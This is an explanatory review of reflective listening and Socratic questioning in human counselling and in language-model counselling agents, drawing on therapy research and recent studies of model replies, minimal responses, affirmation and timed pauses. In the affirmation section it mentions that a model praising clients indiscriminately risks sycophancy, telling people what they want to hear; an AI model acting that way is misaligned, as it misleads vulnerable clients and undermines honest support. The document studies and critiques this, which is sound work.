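# Socratic Questioning and Reflective Listening in Language-Model Counselling Agents

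## The techniques and the evidence for them in human counselling

A counselling agent is a computer program that talks with people about their troubles. Current agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They attract interest partly because many people cannot get timely help from human counsellors, who are too few and cost too much (Qi, 2026, *When Less Is More*). An agent can answer a person with a single message of comfort and advice, or it can work over many turns, repeating back what the person has said and asking questions that help them examine it. Human counsellors (a term that here includes psychotherapists) have worked in this slower way for decades, and agent builders have borrowed two of their techniques in particular. Reflective listening means telling the client, the person who has come for help, what the counsellor has understood.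 Socratic questioning means asking a series of open questions that help the client test a belief.

### One statement, five answers

Suppose a client says, "I froze in the meeting, so everyone knows I'm incompetent." The client describes an event, then treats it as proof that they are incompetent and that everyone knows it. Cognitive therapists call this a negative automatic thought, a quick interpretation under stress that feels like a fact. A counsellor or an agent could respond in at least five ways.

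| Type of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Supportive reply | "That sounds horrible, I'm sorry. It happens to lots of people. Next time, try bringing a few notes." |
| Simple reflection | "You froze, and you think everyone now knows you're incompetent." |
| Complex reflection | "You're scared they saw something you've been working hard to hide." |
| Clarifying reframe | "So a few seconds of silence have come to stand for how good you are at the whole job. Have I understood that right?" |
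| Socratic question | "What did people in the room say or do afterwards that showed you what they thought?" |

A supportive reply comforts, validates or advises without inviting the client to explore further. The one in the table is fine except that it leaves the "so" unquestioned. The tip about notes even treats the client's account as settled and moves on to solutions.

Both reflections are statements. A simple reflection repeats or rephrases what the client said, while a complex reflection adds meaning or feeling that the client implied. This client never used the words "scared" or "hide", so the complex reflection is a guess and may be wrong. Reframing offers the client another way to see the same situation, or helps them find one. A clarifying reframe also checks that the counsellor has understood, which makes it easy for the client to disagree.

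The Socratic question is a single open question that asks for evidence. Socratic questioning is a planned series of open questions that helps the client examine the evidence for a belief and consider alternatives. In strategic questioning, the counsellor chooses each question for a stated purpose, based on what the client has already said. For example, if the client replied that nobody said anything and the chair just moved on, the counsellor might ask what else the chair's moving on could mean, to find a second explanation.

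The sixth and shortest answer is a minimal response, such as "I see", which signals listening and leaves the client room to continue. It might well be the best of the six if the client had only paused for breath.

### Where the techniques come from

Reflective listening goes back to the psychologist Carl Rogers. In *What is Counselling and Counselling Psychology?*, O'Hara recounts how Rogers, Abraham Maslow and other humanistic theorists challenged Freud's psychoanalysis and the behaviourism of Watson and Skinner, which had dominated psychology in the first half of the twentieth century. Demand for mental health care grew enormously after the Second World War, educational and guidance counsellors helped meet it, and counselling became a profession. In Rogers's client-centred method, the counsellor listens from the client's point of view. In 1957 Rogers defined empathy as sensing the client's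 private world as if it were one's own, without ever losing the "as if".

Counsellors use reflections to show clients what they have understood and let them correct it. The word "reflection" is slightly misleading because it suggests a mirror, and some of Rogers's followers prefer "empathic understanding responses". In *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023) define a reflection by its purpose, as a response meant mainly to convey understanding, however well or badly the counsellor does it. They define empathy as the quality of the understanding. A counsellor's use of reflections can therefore differ from the quality of their empathy, and research has found that it does.

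William Miller and Stephen Rollnick built reflections into motivational interviewing (MI), a method that Miller first described in the 1980s for people with drinking problems. MI draws out the client's own reasons for change. It has four core skills: open questions, affirmations (remarks that recognise a strength or an effort), reflections and summaries. When a client expresses both change talk, which leans towards change ("I used to like speaking up"), and sustain talk, which favours staying the same ("I'm better off keeping quiet"), the counsellor will usually reflect the change talk more fully and invite more of it. Researchers use a standard manual, the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI), to judge how closely a session follows the method. The MITI sets numerical thresholds for good practice.

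Socratic questioning has a different history, which Padesky and Kennerley (2023) trace in *Dialogues for Discovery* from Socrates through Alfred Adler, an early colleague of Freud's, to Aaron Beck, the founder of cognitive therapy. Beck held that people's feelings follow from how they interpret an event, so an interpretation that fits the evidence poorly can cause needless distress. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which grew out of this work, helps people test and change unhelpful thoughts and behaviour. CBT counsellors use questions, written exercises and small experiments to help clients reach new conclusions themselves, a method they call guided discovery. For example, the client who froze might ask two trusted colleagues what they remember of the meeting.

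Clara Hill, an American psychologist who studies what counsellors say in sessions, combined such strands in a model for teaching helping skills that has three stages: exploration, insight and action. Reflections and open questions are the main tools for exploration. A clarifying reframe or a run of Socratic questions belongs nearer to insight, when the client begins to see that the "so" is a step they could have taken differently. The last stage is action, such as deciding how to handle the next meeting. The supportive reply in the table jumps from the client's first sentence to this third stage. Some counsellors deliberately start with action, especially with depressed clients who have stopped doing things, so the order is a teaching scheme rather than a rule of therapy.

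### Changing a mind or guiding a discovery

In a 1993 keynote address in London, the psychologist Christine Padesky argued that the purpose of Socratic questioning should be to guide discovery, at a time when many cognitive therapists taught it as a way to change clients' minds. *Action, Dialogue & Discovery* (Padesky, 2019) revisits the talk's central case, a depressed man called Stuart who described himself as a complete failure in every way. One therapist tried to change Stuart's mind by reminding him of his successes. A second helped him work out how he wanted to live. He wanted to talk to his children more, laugh more and encourage them, and he agreed to try this in the coming week.

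Both kinds of conversation can consist entirely of questions. A counsellor who asks "Hasn't your manager praised your work all year?" already knows the answer, and the client knows this, so the client can only concede or argue ("she's just being nice"). When the counsellor asks "What happened in the minute after you froze?", they don't know the answer. Perhaps nothing happened, or perhaps two colleagues exchanged a look, which the counsellor and client would then need to discuss. Writers for the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy call it "provided discovery" when the therapist supplies the conclusion. Padesky (2020), in *Socratic Dialogue Rating Scale & Coding Manual*, tells raters to look for therapists who follow the client's information wherever it leads. A fair test of a question is therefore whether the person asking could accept an answer that supports the client's belief.

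Padesky's other proposal in 1993 was that good Socratic questioning takes more than good questions. It has four stages, which the frozen client could go through like this:

1. Informational questions. Who was there? How long did the silence last? What did the client think it said about them?
2. Empathic listening, with an ear for what is missing. So far the client has not mentioned a single reaction from anyone in the room.
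3. A summary, preferably written down, of what has come up: "I froze for about ten seconds. Nobody commented. Someone asked me a question afterwards."
4. Analytical and synthesising questions, which put the summary next to the belief. Padesky's stock examples are "What do you make of this?" and "How do these ideas fit with your original belief?"

The last stage depends on the third, because a client cannot compare the belief with what came up in the conversation without remembering it. Padesky later renamed the whole process Socratic Dialogue, because the questions are only part of it.

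Padesky's advice conflicts with motivational interviewing (MI) on one point. Padesky now tells therapists to be a "humble parrot" and use only the client's exact words in summaries. A client who says "tough" and hears "challenging" has to stop and work out whether the new word fits, and may wonder what the therapist meant by it. In MI, a complex reflection deliberately changes the client's words to add meaning. A counsellor can follow both traditions at different moments, because Padesky's rule concerns summaries, where clients need to recognise the ideas as their own. However, the drawback Padesky describes applies to every paraphrase.

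The CBT field as a whole has also not settled what the questions are for. In *Unresolved issues regarding the research and practice of cognitive behavior therapy*, Kazantzis, Fairburn and colleagues asked a panel of experts, including Padesky, whether the purpose of guided discovery is to inform clients, correct them or dispute with them. Padesky's view has been very influential, but it rests on clinical judgement, and no trial has compared the two styles over a full course of treatment.

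### Socratic questioning and symptoms

In a 2019 lecture, Padesky recalled that there was no research on Socratic questioning in CBT in 1993. She cited three studies since then relevant to its value.

Braun, Strunk, Sasso and Cooper published the most informative of these studies in 2015. They followed 55 depressed adults through a 16-week course of cognitive therapy, and observers rated how much Socratic questioning the therapist used in each of the first three sessions. Comparing each client's sessions with one another, the researchers found that depression fell further by the next session when the therapist had used more Socratic questioning than usual with that client. One extra standard deviation of Socratic questioning was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points on the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. The association remained after the researchers controlled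 for how good the client thought the working relationship was.

Comparing clients with themselves is a strength of this design because it rules out the explanation that articulate or mildly ill clients are asked more questions and also recover faster. But the questions were not assigned at random, and a therapist may find it easier to work Socratically in a week when the client is already improving. A change of a point and a half is small, though it would matter if it recurred session after session.

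The same research group later studied who benefits and how. Vittorio, Braun and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Bias and Medication Use Moderate the Relation of Socratic Questioning*, found that the size of the effect depended on clients' thinking at the start and on whether they took medication. Vittorio, Murphy and colleagues, in *Using Socratic questioning to promote cognitive change and achieve depressive symptom reduction*, report that changes in clients' thinking accounted for part of the effect. This fits Beck's theory, which predicts that questioning weakens a belief and that mood then improves. The 2021 study also had 55 participants, so these findings probably come from a single group of clients.

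The other two studies in Padesky's lecture add a little evidence. Farmer and colleagues (2017) found that clients with post-traumatic stress disorder improved more when their therapists were more skilled at Socratic questioning. Heiniger, Clark and Egan (2018) showed lay people a ten-minute video of therapy for panic disorder in which the therapist either explained the facts or drew them out with questions. Viewers preferred the Socratic version, thought it more helpful and rated its therapist as more empathetic. However, they were only watching, which is more comfortable than answering the questions themselves.

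Overholser and Beale (2023, *The art and science behind Socratic questioning and guided discovery*) reviewed the literature and found it scant. They concluded that Socratic questioning reduces depression from one session to the next, particularly for patients with a pessimistic bias, but that no research covers how patients fare at the end of therapy. Waltman and colleagues, who studied community clinicians learning CBT, found Socratic questioning to be among the hardest skills to acquire, so it may be less effective when used by ordinary clinicians than by experts.

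### The puzzle about reflections

Researchers have studied motivational interviewing (MI) far more than Socratic questioning, largely because MI specifies how it should work. The counsellor's skills should lead the client to say more in favour of change, and that speech should lead to change in behaviour. Magill and colleagues tested both links in 2014 by pooling 12 studies, most of them on alcohol and drug use, and reported the results as correlations.

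Counsellors who used more motivational interviewing (MI) skills had clients who voiced more change talk, meaning arguments for changing (a correlation of .26). Those clients did not voice any less sustain talk, meaning arguments for staying as they were. Change talk did not predict what clients later did (.06, which could easily be chance), but clients who voiced more sustain talk did worse afterwards (−.24). These results weaken the simple account in which a counsellor draws out change talk and that talk leads the client to change.

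MI combines several skills, and when Elliott and colleagues examined reflections alone, the effect almost disappeared. Their meta-analysis of 43 samples and 2,710 clients found an average correlation of .02 between reflections and client benefit. They found no relation between reflections and the client's next utterance, ratings after the session or symptoms after treatment. Results were equally weak for simple and complex reflections. Correlations were slightly higher for reflections of change talk (.12) and summaries (.15), but neither was statistically reliable. In an older tally of 14 studies, eight showed no relation, five a negative one and one a positive one.

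The lack of a link between more reflections and better client outcomes is less alarming because clients do tend to do better with empathic counsellors. Earlier meta-analyses by some of the same researchers put the correlation between a counsellor's empathy and the client's outcome at .28, which is respectable for psychotherapy research.

Several things could explain this gap. Most of the studies counted reflections without judging their quality, so wrong or badly timed reflections counted as much as good ones. Counsellors may also reflect more when a client is stuck, which would hide any benefit. Elliott and colleagues entered an effect of zero when a study reported only that a result was "not significant", a standard precaution that lowers the average.

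Their explanation is that a reflection is only the middle of a three-part exchange, in which the client describes a trouble, the counsellor offers an understanding of it, and the client confirms or rejects that understanding. They studied these exchanges using conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk, including pauses and sighs. A count of reflections would treat two moments in the therapy of a client, Paula, as the same, although she responded to them very differently. In one session, the therapist made an ambitious guess about why Paula felt like a failure. She fell silent, sighed deeply, waited almost nine seconds and said no. In a later session, the therapist summed up Paula's worry about being assertive without being aggressive, staying close to her own words, and the two were nodding together before the therapist had finished.

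Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues found more hopeful results in a much larger study, *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*. They used software to transcribe and label 2,974 sessions from a university counselling centre, with 610 clients and 48 therapists. Reflections made up 14.7% of what the therapists said and open questions 3.9%. Clients whose therapists used more of either had fewer symptoms at the end, after allowing for how distressed the clients were at the start. The effects were small, with clients of therapists one standard deviation above average on reflections finishing about a tenth of a standard deviation better off. The pattern did not hold within a single therapist's caseload, where clients who received more reflections than the others did no better.

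The finding may mean that good counsellors reflect and ask a lot but also do other things that help, or that they adjust how much they reflect and ask to each client, so that the clients who get less need less. The data cannot show which. The measurements were also rough. The software got about 30% of words wrong, and its coding of reflections agreed only moderately with that of human coders. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells this kind of analysis. But the finding does fit with the case of Paula, since the benefit seems to depend more on the counsellor's general way of working than on the number of reflections a given client hears.

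Plain support can still help. Zhang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 31 randomised trials in which supportive counselling for depression had roughly three quarters of the effect of established treatments. But this counselling includes attentive listening and reflection over many sessions, so we can infer little from this figure about the effect of a single comforting message.

### How clients take questions

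Questions have mixed immediate effects. *The use of questions in psychotherapy* (Williams, 2023) reviewed studies of what happens in a session after a therapist asks a question. Open questions were associated with more emotional expression and exploration of feelings. But questions were also associated with clients seeing the therapist as less empathic and less helpful, and with sessions that felt less smooth. The studies were naturalistic, so these negative associations may be partly because therapists ask more questions when a session is already going badly.

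In a small 1988 study by Hill and colleagues, clients who watched recordings of their own sessions rated open questions among the least helpful things their therapists did. Yet the more open questions and paraphrases therapists used, the more their clients' anxiety fell, so a question may be both unpleasant and useful. In *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, Kadur and colleagues (2020) collected eight studies that linked therapists' statements to symptoms, and also found correlations in both directions. How many questions a counsellor should ask per reflection remains in dispute.

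Experiments could settle some of this, but few researchers are willing to script a real therapist. In *Comparing researcher-curated AI-drafted feedback styles for negative automatic thought believability*, Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026) used written replies instead. They asked 389 adults, mostly students, to imagine one of four stressful situations. In one, much like the running example, the person hesitates while speaking in public and concludes that others must think they performed badly. Each participant rated how believable the negative thought was, read one reply and rated the thought again. A language model had drafted the replies and the researchers had edited them. Each reply was neutral, empathetic or Socratic, or began with empathy and then asked about the evidence.

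Of the two single-style replies, the empathetic one seemed more understanding and eased bad feeling more, while the Socratic one led people to write better balanced alternatives to the negative thought. The combined reply lowered belief in the thought the most, followed by the Socratic reply and then the empathetic one, and all three lowered it more than neutral information did. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is better evidence of cause than any of the therapy studies above. But the situation was much simpler than therapy, since participants imagined a setback and read a single text to which they could not reply. Testing whether offering comfort before examining the evidence still works best when the client can answer back would require a live conversation.

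### Why a language model answers at once

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the conversation so far and any instructions from the developer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They then train it on sample conversations and on judgements about which of two replies is better. This later training probably explains much of the habit of comforting and advising straight away. A judge who compares two answers to "I froze in the meeting, so everyone knows I'm incompetent" will tend to find sympathy plus three tips more helpful than "You froze, and you think everyone now knows." The reflection is valuable for what the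 client says next, which the judge usually never sees. Many current models reason privately before they answer and could use that step to plan a conversation, but training that rewarded complete answers does little to encourage them to hold one back.

Qi's experiments show how strongly a language model can default to longer replies. Qi collected 284 moments from Chinese counselling dialogues where the human counsellor had given only a minimal response, and asked GPT-5.4, a leading OpenAI model at the time, to write the next reply. Under a general prompt, GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal response, and its replies averaged 132 characters, against about five for the counsellors. When instructed to prefer a minimal response while the client was still expressing feelings or describing an experience, it gave one 97% of the time. However, every moment in the test called for a minimal response, so a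 model could score that well by always being brief.

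## Writing reflections and knowing when to say less

A one-line instruction is enough to make a model answer "I see". Writing a good reflection is harder, and the best guidance comes from the training of human counsellors.

### From a client's sentence to a reflection

SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government manual for addiction counsellors, describes a reflection as a guess that the client can confirm or correct. The manual's example is a client who drinks because they are lonely. "Lonely" could mean that the client has lost a spouse, finds it hard to make friends, or never knows what to say to their family. The counsellor thinks back over the conversation for clues, picks the likeliest meaning, offers it ("You drink because it is hard for you to make friends") and waits for the client's response.

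An agent can go through similar steps with "I froze in the meeting, so everyone knows I'm incompetent":

1. Find the content. The client froze, and has concluded something about what other people think.
2. Find the feeling. The client doesn't name one. Shame and fear would both fit.
3. Find the implied meaning. The telling word is "knows". People can only know what is true, so the client seems to regard the incompetence as an old fact that has now come out.
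4. Choose simple or complex. With a single sentence to go on, a simple reflection is safer. If the client has already talked about overpreparing for every meeting, a guess about hiding something has some support.
5. Phrase it as a statement: "You're scared they saw something you've been working hard to hide."
6. Check it against the client's words. Every addition should trace back to something the client said. The belief should also stay a belief. "You think everyone now knows" is accurate, whereas "everyone now knows" would have the agent agreeing.
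7. Stop, and let the client correct it.

The fifth step can depend on a single word. CASAA (2015), the University of New Mexico centre that publishes the MITI manual, gives the example of a client whose mother phones four times a day. Coders count "You're having a hard time figuring out what your mother really wants" as a complex reflection, but if the counsellor starts the same sentence with "Are you", they count it as a question. Teachers of the method prefer statements because questions tend to interrupt the client's flow. A reflection followed by "Is that right?" counts as both a reflection and a question. This tag can be useful in written chat, where there is no tone of voice to show that a reflection is a guess, but an agent that always added it would ask a question on every turn.

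Simple and complex reflections can be hard to tell apart. When a client says they could kill someone over a third speeding ticket, the MITI manual classifies "You're furious about this" as simple, because the client has nearly said so already, and "This is the last straw for you" as complex. Coders who can't decide between the two classify the reflection as simple.

A complex reflection can easily go too far. Suppose the agent tells the client who froze in a meeting, "You've felt like a fraud your whole career, and part of you wanted them to see it." The client never mentioned their career, feeling like a fraud or wanting to be exposed, and will probably reply, "What? No, I just froze." UNC School of Medicine (2025) cites a rule of thumb from Miller and Rollnick: if the client balks, the counsellor has jumped too far too fast, and if the conversation goes in circles, the reflections are probably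 too simple. For example, the agent says "You froze in the meeting" and the client says "Yes", then the agent says "And you feel incompetent" and the client says "Yes, I just said that." If the client balks, the agent can restart from the client's own words ("It was one meeting, and you froze").

Human counsellors have more evidence than text agents when they check a guess. Paula's therapist heard a sigh and a nine-second silence before Paula said no. A text agent gets only the next message, and a client who disagrees may type "I guess" and change the subject. SAMHSA tells counsellors that they are on target if the client keeps talking and expands on the statement. By that test, an agent should probably treat a flat "I guess" as a sign that it guessed wrong.

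### Machines that wrote and scored reflections

Researchers were working on automatic reflections well before ChatGPT. In 2017 Pérez-Rosas and colleagues studied how software could predict empathic behaviour in counselling sessions, and in 2020 Shen and colleagues used an early generative model to write reflections. In 2022 Min and colleagues released PAIR, a scorer that came with a dataset of single exchanges, each with a client's statement and a counsellor's reply. One exchange, reprinted in *VERVE* (2023), is similar in structure to the running example. A client whose mother died of breast cancer says they know they will die of it too. The dataset ranks a reply about the client's worry (complex) above one that repeats the belief (simple), and puts "Are you giving up?" last. VERVE is a system that rewrites simple reflections and non-reflections into complex ones.

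Ranking complex reflections above simple ones made the problem easy to train on, but it depended on the assumption that a complex reflection is always better. Elliott and colleagues later found no sign that clients benefit more from complex reflections. The ranking also doesn't measure whether a reflection's guess about what the client means is right.

A newer scoring rule has the same gap. *StoryMI* (2026), a system that generates therapy dialogues, classifies a reflection by how close it is in meaning to the client's words and how much of its wording is new. A reflection is a repeat if its similarity is above 0.9 (where 1 is identical) and less than 15% of its wording is new. A looser pair of thresholds defines a rephrase, and everything further from the client's words counts as complex. Under this rule the "fraud" reflection would be complex, and so would a reflection meant for a different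 client. The paper's own example has this problem too. The client says only "I feel so tired", and the complex reflection, "It sounds like you are exhausted by the pressure", refers to pressure the client hasn't mentioned.

### Formulaic reflections

Current models write single reflections without much trouble. Their faults show up when the reflections pile up, in one message or over a conversation.

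Some handouts for trainee counsellors suggest starting a reflection with "It sounds like you...", which helps beginners and signals that a guess is coming. But the reflection is complete without the phrase, and a client who reads it at the top of six messages will stop taking it as a guess. Model replies also tend to repeat the same structure. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) labelled the moves in replies to people seeking support on Reddit. Nearly every model reply paraphrased the post, usually with some validation of the feelings, and then alternated advice and information with more paraphrase and comfort. One template of this kind matched 83–90% of replies from three models and 40% of replies from human writers with a psychology background. On a fresh set of 1,000 posts, it matched 60–83% of replies from three newer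 models and 6% of highly rated Reddit comments.

Readers rated the model replies in the smaller set as more empathic than the human ones, so the template works well for a single message, but a counselling client reads it repeatedly. The models also wrote to a 150-word limit, and all six are older than today's.

*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compared 322 real conversations in which people sought emotional support from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or Llama 2 with 50 conversations between humans. When a model used a move such as validation or advice in one turn, it had a 0.50–0.56 chance of using the same move in the next, against 0.27 for the human supporters. Some of this gap arises because the models gave advice in most of their turns, so advice would often recur anyway. However, the models were also much more likely to use a move if they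 had just used it than if they hadn't, which was hardly true of the humans. People whose agent repeated itself more were less willing to come back (a correlation of −0.29). *HEART* (2026), a benchmark of emotional support dialogue, likewise found that models relied on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement where humans varied their approach.

Software that compares the meaning of consecutive replies detected almost none of the repetition, because the topic changes while the conversational move stays the same. Zhan and colleagues therefore trained a small model with a reward for varying its conversational moves from its previous turn, as long as the reply still scored well for empathy. Repetition fell by 26%, and empathy scores rose.

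Human counsellors can be formulaic too. In *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025), a study of an agent that talks to people about their diet, about 94% of both the agent's and the human counsellors' turns opened with a reflection, and 90% closed with an open question. *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026) used a prompt that included a warning that ending every response with a question can seem mechanistic.

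Making every reflection complex is another fault. *CAMI* (2025) reports that one agent it tested made 82% of its reflections complex, and interprets this as a possible sign of overuse. With each complex reflection, the client has to check a guess about their inner life. Several in a row can feel like an examination, even if they are all correct. Simple reflections can give the client a rest in between, though UNC School of Medicine warns that they tend to make a conversation move very slowly.

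Agents also stack reflections in one message: "You froze, and it was horrible. You're scared they saw something you've been hiding. You hold yourself to very high standards." A client who disagrees with only the last sentence has to pick it out, say so, and still respond to the rest. This matters less in speech, where the client can murmur "yeah" or "no" along the way, and some of the MITI manual's model answers string several reflections together. But the manual gives a counsellor's whole turn one code however many reflections it contains, so its counts don't distinguish a stacked message from a single well-judged sentence. Developers have to forbid stacking directly. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026), where one model audits another's replies, prompts the counselling agent not to add extra reflections when it revises a reply and not to repeat a summary.

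*Please Reach Out* (2026) measured how eight general-purpose models replied to people disclosing mental health problems. Replies averaged 358 words, with model averages ranging from 145 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 808 for Gemma 3 12B, and many listed suggestions in bullet points. A client can miss a good reflection in a message like that. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) reports that model answers were more hedged and harder to read than those of human therapists. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), clinicians judged how models responded when the working relationship with a client had gone wrong. They thought the replies often contained the right elements, such as validation and next steps, but introduced them too quickly and too generally. Their most common complaint was that the model moved on to solutions before engaging with the client's emotions.

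### Minimal responses

Sometimes a two-word reply is best. If the client had typed "I froze in the meeting" and paused, "I see" might have prompted them to type the rest of the sentence, which contains the belief. An immediate reflection about how awful freezing feels might have led the conversation away from that belief.

Qi measured how often counsellors give brief listening responses in seven collections of counselling dialogues in English, Chinese and Japanese. Qi first selected counsellor turns of at most ten English words, or 15 Chinese or Japanese characters, that came just before a client turn of some length, then removed questions, advice, greetings and thanks. Qi used GPT-5.4-mini to classify the remaining turns in context and kept those that signalled listening ("uh-huh") or offered brief empathy ("that sounds difficult"). Qi checked samples by hand and agreed with the model more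 than 94% of the time.

Language models wrote four of the collections, and 74 of the roughly 911,000 counsellor turns in those four were minimal responses. In the three human collections, minimal responses made up about 4% of turns in Chinese text chats, 5% in Japanese text chats and 21% in transcripts of face-to-face sessions in English. A text agent should therefore probably aim nearer to one turn in twenty than one in five, although the collections also differ in language and counsellors. The 4% and 5% are likely undercounts, because Qi merged consecutive messages from the same person, so an "I see" isn't counted when the counsellor followed it with a longer message.

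In Qi's test of moments that called for a minimal response, GPT-5.4 gave one in Chinese only when told to. The Japanese results were similar:

| Who replied | Minimal responses | Risk of interrupting the client (0–5) | Quality score (maximum 2.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese: GPT-5.4, general prompt | 0% | 3.62 | 2.23 |
| Chinese: GPT-5.4, told to prefer minimal responses | 97% | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Chinese: human counsellors | 100% | 0.12 | 0.46 |
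| Japanese: GPT-5.4, general prompt | 0% | 2.81 | 2.12 |
| Japanese: GPT-5.4, told to prefer minimal responses | 82% | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| Japanese: human counsellors | 100% | 0.01 | 0.52 |

Two smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave the scores in the last two columns. The quality score averages marks for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety, using a rubric from earlier research. GPT-5.4's uninstructed replies got nearly full marks for quality even though they interrupted the client, while the human counsellors' replies interrupted nobody and got about a fifth of the marks. Across all the models and prompts, the quality score rose with the risk of interruption (correlation 0.89). A developer who used such a score to choose between two versions of an agent would tend to pick the one more likely to interrupt clients.

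Qi also tested models trained on counselling dialogues. Two Chinese models trained on synthetic dialogues almost never gave a minimal response. Models trained on human dialogues did so 13% of the time in Chinese and 83% in Japanese, without any instruction. The Japanese model's replies averaged only 13 characters, so its high rate may only mean that it learned to be brief all the time.

Checking this would need a second set of moments where a minimal response would be wrong because the client has finished or asked a question. For example, "I see" would be a poor reply to "Do you think I should resign?" Qi acknowledges that the study covers isolated moments and no real clients, and that an agent that kept answering "Hmm" could become irritating.

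### Affirmation

KokoroChat, the Japanese collection in Qi's study, consists of 6,589 hour-long text sessions. In each, a trained counsellor or trainee worked with a person playing a client, who afterwards scored the session out of 100. In *Beyond Reflection*, Inaba (2026) used these scores to examine which counsellor behaviours go with good sessions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted all 306,495 counsellor messages into 11 types and rated the client's distress throughout each session. Validating a feeling, as in "That must have been painful for you", counted as reflection, not affirmation. Affirmations made up 9.9% of counsellor messages in the best-scoring third of sessions and 6.5% in the worst-scoring third. The share of reflections barely differed (20.4% against 18.4%), while both open and closed questions were more common in the worst sessions. Short signals of listening were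 slightly more common in the best sessions (7.5% against 5.7%) but were unrelated to changes in distress.

Distress also fell further in sessions with more affirmation (a correlation of −0.20). More reflection was associated with a very slightly smaller fall in distress, after Inaba adjusted for how distressed clients were at the start. Inaba found that counsellors were more likely to affirm when the client's current distress was higher, and that affirmation early in a session was already associated with a better outcome. Both findings count against the possibility that counsellors simply affirm clients who are already feeling better. A statistical model trained on KokoroChat also predicted, very weakly (a correlation of −0.07), which people felt better after English-language chats with untrained supporters.

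These are small associations from role-played sessions, and Inaba calls affirmation a marker of quality rather than a cause. Good counsellors may affirm more and also do other things well. Gemini also mislabelled some messages. When two people checked a sample, it had found every affirmation they had, but about a third of the messages it called affirmations were something else, usually reflections, paraphrases or thanks. The sample contained only about ten affirmations.

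An agent should not simply praise its clients more. SAMHSA separates affirmation from praise and advises counsellors to start with "you" instead of "I", so "You have worked really hard" is better than "I am proud of you". It also recommends naming specific behaviour. The frozen client's first message contains nothing specific to affirm, and "You're obviously very competent!" would contradict the client without evidence. If the agent later learns that the client answered a question after freezing, it can truthfully say "You froze, and you still answered the next question", which also bears on the client's belief. Inaba warns that a model that gives positive feedback indiscriminately risks sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

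### Pauses

An agent can also say less by waiting before it speaks. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear You in Silence*, studied ten counselling videos on YouTube and sorted 289 moments by what the listener did and how long they stayed silent. They ended up with eight strategies:

| Situation | Silence | Share of moments |
|---|---|---|
| Client asks directly for information or advice | none | 29% |
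| Client is vague or contradictory | 2–3 seconds | 27% |
| Client wants a feeling acknowledged | 1–2 seconds, partway through the reply | 22% |
| Client voices a rigid belief | 2–3 seconds | 6% |
| Client is immersed in an emotional story | 3–15 seconds | 6% |
| Client's story trails off | 2–3 seconds | 4% |
| Client is stuck in blame or hopelessness | 5–6 seconds | 4% |
| Client is in intense pain | 3–16 seconds | 2% |

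"Everyone knows I'm incompetent" is a rigid belief, so the frozen client would get a pause of two or three seconds and then a gentle question about the experience.

The researchers built these rules into an agent running on GPT-4o. For each message, the agent picked a strategy, waited for the time matched to that strategy and showed a line such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly". Fifty people, most of them students, each had one conversation about a career problem and one about a relationship problem, both based on a story they had read. Half used the paced agent, and the other half used a version that replied as fast as it could. People found the paced agent more human-like, smoother and more interactive in both conversations. They felt more listened to and trusted its care more only in the career conversation, and they did not trust its competence more in either.

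With twelve comparisons (six ratings in each of two conversations) and only 25 people per group, some of these differences could be due to chance. Only the difference in interactivity would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. People may also have liked something other than the pauses, since the paced agent had instructions about what to say in each situation, such as restating a vague remark and inviting the client to go on. The researchers compared the meaning of the two agents' replies and found no difference, but that kind of comparison missed the repeated moves in Zhan and colleagues' data. An experiment that gave both agents the same words and changed only the timing would show whether the pauses themselves matter.

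People who used the paced agent also wrote more emotion words and used "I" and "my" more often. But these were total counts, and they took many more turns, so this doesn't show that they disclosed anything deeper. Their individual messages were barely longer (19.9 words against 18.2).

Some participants disliked the waiting. One wondered whether the system was malfunctioning, and another thought that instant feedback was the whole advantage of an AI. But several said the wait made the agent seem to be thinking carefully, although the program was only running a timer. The researchers warn that a long silence raises expectations, so a generic reply after one may do more harm than an immediate generic reply, and that a client in crisis could take the silence for abandonment.

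## Asking Socratic questions that lead somewhere

Reflections and pauses help a client say more, but the client who froze could talk for an hour and still believe that everyone knows they're incompetent. Socratic questions are for examining the belief itself. Current models can easily write one good question, but it is harder to ask several in a row, each building on the last answer, and end with a conclusion the client reached.

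### Five types of question

The question types that agents use come from schools. Paul and Elder (2006), in *The Thinker's Guide to the Art of Socratic Questioning*, gave teachers lists of questions for getting students to examine their own reasoning. Richard Paul's original list had six types, and a later version, which *Questions for a Socratic Dialogue* reprints, has nine. Roh, Yoon and Oh (2026), in *SleepPathfinder*, used five of them in an agent for people with insomnia. Applied to the client who froze, the five look like this:

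| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying | Find out what the client means | "When you say 'everyone', who do you have in mind?" |
| Probing assumptions | Bring out a rule the client takes for granted | "What does freezing say about a person, as you see it?" |
| Probing evidence | Find out what the belief rests on | "What did your manager say or do afterwards?" |
| Exploring consequences | See where the belief leads | "If you go on believing this, what will you do at the next meeting?" |
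| Exploring alternatives | Look for other explanations | "What else could that look have meant?" |

Paul and Elder also suggest asking where a belief came from ("How did you come to believe that?"), which the five types leave out. This is useful in counselling because the answer can reveal a good reason for a client's fear. For example, a client may dread silence because their first boss mocked them for hesitating.

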